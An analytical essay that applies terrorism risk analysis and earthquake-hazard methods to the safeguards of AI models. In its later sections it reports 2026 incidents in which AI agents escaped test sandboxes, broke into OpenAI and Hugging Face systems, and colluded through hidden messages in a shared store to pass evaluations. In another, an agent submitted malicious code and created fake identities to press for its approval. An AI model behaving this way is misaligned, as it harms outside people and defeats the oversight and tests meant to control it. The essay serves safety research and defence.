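Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula can misdirect spending, partly because it leaves out links between the three numbers. Suppose guards are at a site half of the time, and an attack has a 10% chance of success when they are there and 90% when they aren't (invented figures). The average vulnerability is 50%, so with one attack every ten years the formula gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 successful attacks a year. Unlike earthquakes, which are equally likely at any hour, attackers who watch the site will come when the guards have left, so the rate is 0.1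 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) similarly explained that attackers look for targets that are both weak and valuable, so the probability of an attack changes when the defender strengthens one. It advised the department to consider alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, such as game theory or models that update as attackers respond. It found only the department's methods for natural disasters adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested the validity of the others.

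Rarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because some earthquake disasters also have no precedent. The review describes one that could breach many kilometres of old levees east of San Francisco, let salt water into the river delta and interrupt a major part of Los Angeles's water supply for nine months. Strengthening the levees would not cause the earthquake to happen somewhere else, whereas an attacker might respond to stronger defences by choosing another target.

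Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010, calling expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster, since both judgements depend on what the analyst knows. Their view has some merit, because a probability can express ignorance about a person's decision as well as about a geological fault, and a good analyst will allow for the attacker's likely reaction.

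Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers might react to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The third attack then becomes the most likely, whichever one the experts put there, so any ranking they produce will be wrong.

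Secrecy would solve that problem, but not the one in another of their examples, where an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. With no defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend everything on defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a success of that plan to 100,000, or split the money, which cuts the deaths from a success of either plan to 200,000. The expected deaths below follow from these figures.

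| Defence | Attacker knows only the odds | Attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who knows only the odds always picks B, so the defender should too. But an attacker who can test B in advance will switch to A whenever B is going to fail, which makes splitting the money better. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% are correct in both columns, but they aren't enough to choose a defence. Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here is splitting the money.

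By their own numbers, being able to test B raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. This counts against their suggestion that well-informed attackers may be less dangerous because they will skip attacks they know would fail. An AI developer should therefore be wary of letting people test its safeguards without limit, even if many of them give up.

Past records can mislead a defender for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invented this example:

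| Attackers | Success with plan A | Success with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both kinds of attacker, and looks weak in the bottom row only because mostly ordinary attackers have tried it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the elite attackers switch to B, they will succeed more often. A developer's misuse records could hide the same pattern, so each entry should include an estimate of the attacker's skill.

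Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox pointed out in their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the attackers have. They added that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is true, but Ezell and colleagues had claimed only that the formula was a useful first indicator, which it could be without always being right. Brown and Cox's stronger point is that nobody had shown that the formula did better than chance.

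Brown and Cox go too far when they cite Philip Tetlock's research to say that expert probabilities for political and military events are slightly worse than random guesses. Some people did much better than chance in forecasting tournaments that Tetlock later helped to run. But the organisers chose questions that would soon be answered, and the people whose actions were being forecast had little reason to change their plans in response. Neither condition holds for a rare attack on a safeguard whose strength the attacker can test.

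For AI safeguards, attackers' adaptation makes the hazard curve (how often attacks of each strength occur) less reliable, more so than the fragility curve (how likely safeguards are to fail against them). The National Research Council notes that analysts study vulnerability to earthquakes and attacks in much the same way, and that they can estimate attackers' success rates by having people play the attackers, as red teams do. The nuclear rule avoids the dispute over estimating attack frequency by leaving frequency out, but nobody can then say how much risk remains.

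### Moving the attack instead of stopping it

Cox proposes instead that the defender work out how attackers would best respond to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the best outcome. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox and colleagues calling such models practical.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten groups a year try to get dangerous help from a developer's model. They can use the chat website or the programming interface that other companies build on, and they choose whichever gives them the better chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success on the two routes, the number of successes a year is:

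10 × the larger of p₁ and p₂

| Safeguards | Chance through the website | Chance through the interface | Successes if attackers stay put | Successes if they switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 20% | 3 a year | 3 a year |
| Much stronger on the website | 3% | 20% | 0.3 a year | 2 a year |
| Moderately stronger on both | 10% | 10% | 1 a year | 1 a year |

A developer that treats the attack rate on each route as fixed will choose the option in the second row and report a 90% fall in risk, when the actual fall is a third. The option in the third row is better, although it leaves the website weaker. Earthquakes differ because strengthening one building doesn't make its neighbour shake harder.

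Attackers can also move from one company's model to another's. FAR.AI's tests showed that some models are much easier to jailbreak than others, so a group that fails against a strong safeguard can try a model with a weaker one. The careful developer's record improves, but the public may be nearly as exposed as before. This is a reason for regulators to set one design-basis threat for all developers of similarly dangerous models.

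Some attackers give up instead of switching. The National Research Council warns that an analysis will overstate the value of a defence if it ignores switching, and understate it if it ignores deterrence. If half of the ten groups would give up when faced with a 10% chance of success, the figure in the third row would fall to 0.5 successes a year. A developer rarely knows how many would give up, so it should report the result with and without deterrence.

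### When attackers share what works

The failure-rate formulas treat each attack as a separate event, but a prompt that defeats a filter takes almost no effort to share, so successful attacks can come in clusters.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard allows an average of one success a year. If the successes are independent, the chance of ten years without one is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose someone finds a way through once every 20 years on average, and 20 groups each use it once before the developer fixes it. The average is still one success a year, but the chance of ten years without one is exp(−0.5), or 61%. Ten years without a success would therefore be excellent evidence that the average is below one a year if successes were independent, but very weak evidence if they came in clusters like this.

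Earthquakes also cluster. Cornell's original method left out aftershocks, and the Northridge earthquake exposed the same flaw in about 100 buildings. Unlike the owners of those buildings, an AI developer can shorten a cluster while it is happening. If a jailbreak reaches new groups at a steady pace and 20 would use it in a month, a fix within a week would reduce that to about five. For this kind of failure, faster repair may help more than making the safeguard harder to break.

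### Is safety engineering the wrong model?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubts that safety engineering is a good model for AI. The difficulty with an airliner is managing the complexity of a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test. An AI system is a fairly simple arrangement around a component nobody understands well, and its worst risks come from an adversary, who could be a user or the AI itself. Shlegeris therefore expects safety cases to lead people towards bad analogies. Protection against disloyal employees may be a closer analogy, because an employer also has to rely on people whose intentions it can't inspect.

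A safety case can account for an adversary who adapts to the safeguards. A developer can state what the adversary is able to do, assume that the adversary does it as cleverly as possible, and argue that the safeguards still hold. Researchers in AI control already do this with AI models. They assume that a model may be working against them and test whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. A facility can use separate arguments for natural hazards and adversaries, as nuclear plants do when they set a design level for earthquakes and a design-basis threat for attackers at the same reactor.

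With this reply, a safety case keeps its structure, but the developer still has no return period for a clever adversary, and nobody can be sure that the red team thought of everything. Some defenders of safety cases accept this. They argue that if no one can write a convincing case for a very capable model, that reflects how dangerous the model is and is a reason to do more research before building it. Shlegeris has conceded that a developer could in theory make a case for some systems without treating the AI as an adversary.

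### Earthquakes that people cause

Most natural earthquake hazard changes so slowly that engineers can use one hazard curve for decades. The hazard from earthquakes caused by industry changes faster, and it is a closer match for AI because human decisions raise and lower it.

Before 2009, Oklahoma usually had one or two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more. In 2015 it had about 900. Oil and gas companies were pumping large amounts of wastewater deep underground, where it raised the pressure in old faults and allowed them to slip. The US Geological Survey left these earthquakes out of its 2014 national maps, which look 50 years ahead, because nobody could say how much wastewater companies would inject over that time. Instead, it published one-year forecasts for 2016, 2017 and 2018. In the first forecast, the chance of damage was as high as about 12% in parts of Oklahoma and Kansas, similar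 to hazardous parts of California.

Brooks, Stein and colleagues (2018) compared the 2016 forecast with the shaking that people reported that year and found that it did well, with shaking exceeding the mapped values at about the expected share of places. The forecast was least accurate in northern Texas, where it overstated the hazard, probably because companies had cut back on injection. Each forecast relied on recent earthquakes and assumed that injection would continue much as before, so it could fail if the people causing the hazard changed what they did.

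In early 2016 Oklahoma's regulators called for companies in the most active areas to reduce wastewater disposal by about 40% from its 2014 level. Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more fell to about 600 that year, 300 in 2017 and 200 in 2018. Oil prices had also fallen, which would have reduced disposal anyway, so the decline wasn't due to the rules alone. The rules also didn't work at once, because pressure keeps spreading through rock after the pumping slows. In September 2016 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in the state, struck near Pawnee.

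Britain tried a stricter rule for fracking, in which companies inject fluid to crack rock and release gas. Companies had to stop injecting if they caused an earthquake of magnitude 0.5 or more, which is far too small to feel. In August 2019, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck at a site in Lancashire while no injection was under way, and the government halted fracking in England that November. Even with such a low threshold, pausing injection could not guarantee that the next earthquake would be smaller.

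In the Netherlands, the problem was that the government acted late. Gas extraction from the Groningen field had caused small earthquakes for years before one of magnitude 3.6 damaged many houses in 2012. In January 2013, the mining regulator advised the government to cut production as quickly as realistically possible. The government ordered more studies, and production rose that year. The government later cut production in stages and closed the field permanently in 2024. There are fewer earthquakes now, but the ground continues to settle and smaller ones still occur.

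An AI developer resembles the gas company more than the owner of a building near a natural fault. It decides when to release a stronger model, so it knows before anyone else that the hazard is about to change. It may also be unable to reverse the change quickly, because even after it withdraws a model, attackers keep the skills, tools and stolen data they gained from it.

### The attackers of 2026

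The hazard for AI safeguards changed abruptly in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its ability to hack computer systems. The UK's AISI found that the model stood out in chaining hacking tasks together into a full attack, though it was not much better than other recent models at the individual tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A threat estimate that assumed steady progress would therefore have been about seven months out of date on the day the model was announced.

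In July the attacker was the AI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in a hacking test escaped the environment meant to isolate them, broke into parts of the company's research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No one had told the agents to do this. They were trying to pass the test, and many were stuck on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

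The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to pass on methods by leaving messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them took part, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. This was an extreme case of clustered failures, because once one agent had found a way out, the others didn't need to find their own. A calculation that treated them as 1,200 independent attempts would have been badly wrong.

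AISI had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

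AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, but most belonged to a single sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and material left by an earlier one. The count therefore does not support a rate of 19 in 122. Even nine in 43 is uncertain as a rate, because the runs were not fully independent.

The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI's agents also ran without the full safeguards that customers get, and the company later found that its usual product settings could make break-ins during the same test more than 100 times rarer. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI would attack someone in ordinary use. But they show that a design-basis threat that lists only criminals, spies and employees is incomplete, as the map of known faults was before the Northridge earthquake.

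The model in the AISI case may have thought that its victims were part of the exercise, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies.

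Some incidents also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The company found three by searching about 141,000 records in July. The fourth, from January, came to light only in August, when staff discovered records the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. As with the cracked joints from the 1989 earthquake, people found the earlier incidents because a later event prompted them to look.

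### What the developers and testers changed

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, a threshold too high to address this danger. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the requirement did not apply to it.

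OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and changed its rules. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors every test and trial-and-error training run in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. This uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

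OpenAI soon had to apply the revised rules to a new model, Astra. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened monitoring without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September and named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as dangers that safeguards must cover. This amounts to adding an attacker to the design-basis threat. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, so the revision took about six weeks from the discovery of the incident.

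That is much faster than building codes change, which takes years, but the speed has a drawback. The company that wrote the new requirements also judged that it had met them, under pressure to release a product. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such frontier training run. It regards full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

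AISI acknowledged that it had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI now requires a reason for granting it and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. In October, AISI (2026) explained its new principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This puts the reply to Shlegeris into practice by assuming an adversary without estimating how likely one is.

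### Expiry dates and triggers

A threat level for AI needs an expiry date because a safeguard can lose strength without anyone touching it. Attackers get better tools, including better AI. If the safeguard is M times as strong as it needs to be today, and new tools halve the hours needed to defeat it every h months, the margin runs out after:

h × log₂ M months

| Strength today, compared with the strength needed | Hours halve every 3 months | Hours halve every 6 months | Hours halve every 12 months |
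|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 times | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

A safeguard that only just meets its design level starts to fall short immediately. A safeguard with some margin lasts longer, but the margin runs out sooner if the number of attackers also grows. In the earlier misuse example with k = 1, twice as many attackers require a safeguard twice as strong. If the hours needed for an attack halve every six months, a fourfold margin lasts twelve months when the number of attackers is constant, but only eight when it doubles every year.

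Nobody has a reliable value for h, but a developer could estimate one by giving a new red team the latest tools every few months and repeating the same test on an unchanged copy of the safeguard. Until it has done this several times, it should choose a short period. Six months would be a cautious starting point, though this is a judgement and not a result of the formula.

The Mythos Preview jump shows why a date is not enough. A developer that had approved its threat level in March would have relied on it until September. Some events should therefore reopen the threat level early:

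- The developer is about to release a more capable model, or to give an existing one new tools or access. This trigger comes before the hazard rises, so it is the most useful.
- An attack anywhere in the industry comes from a kind of attacker that the design-basis threat leaves out.
- A repeated test shows that attackers need much less time than the expiry date assumed.
- Someone publishes a method that defeats several developers' safeguards.

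A trigger also needs to specify what action must follow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the agents' activity on 27 June, about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those messages meant. The Dutch government was warned in 2013 and ordered studies. In both cases, the people who received the warning were free to carry on.

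OpenAI's 30-minute rule corrects this by making a pause the default, so that staff have to justify continuing. A developer could apply the same idea to the threat level as a whole. If a trigger occurs or the expiry date passes, and nobody approves a new assessment within a fixed time, access to the model's most dangerous abilities would narrow automatically. That time should not be too long, because the worst event can come after the operator has begun to cut back, as in Oklahoma and Lancashire.
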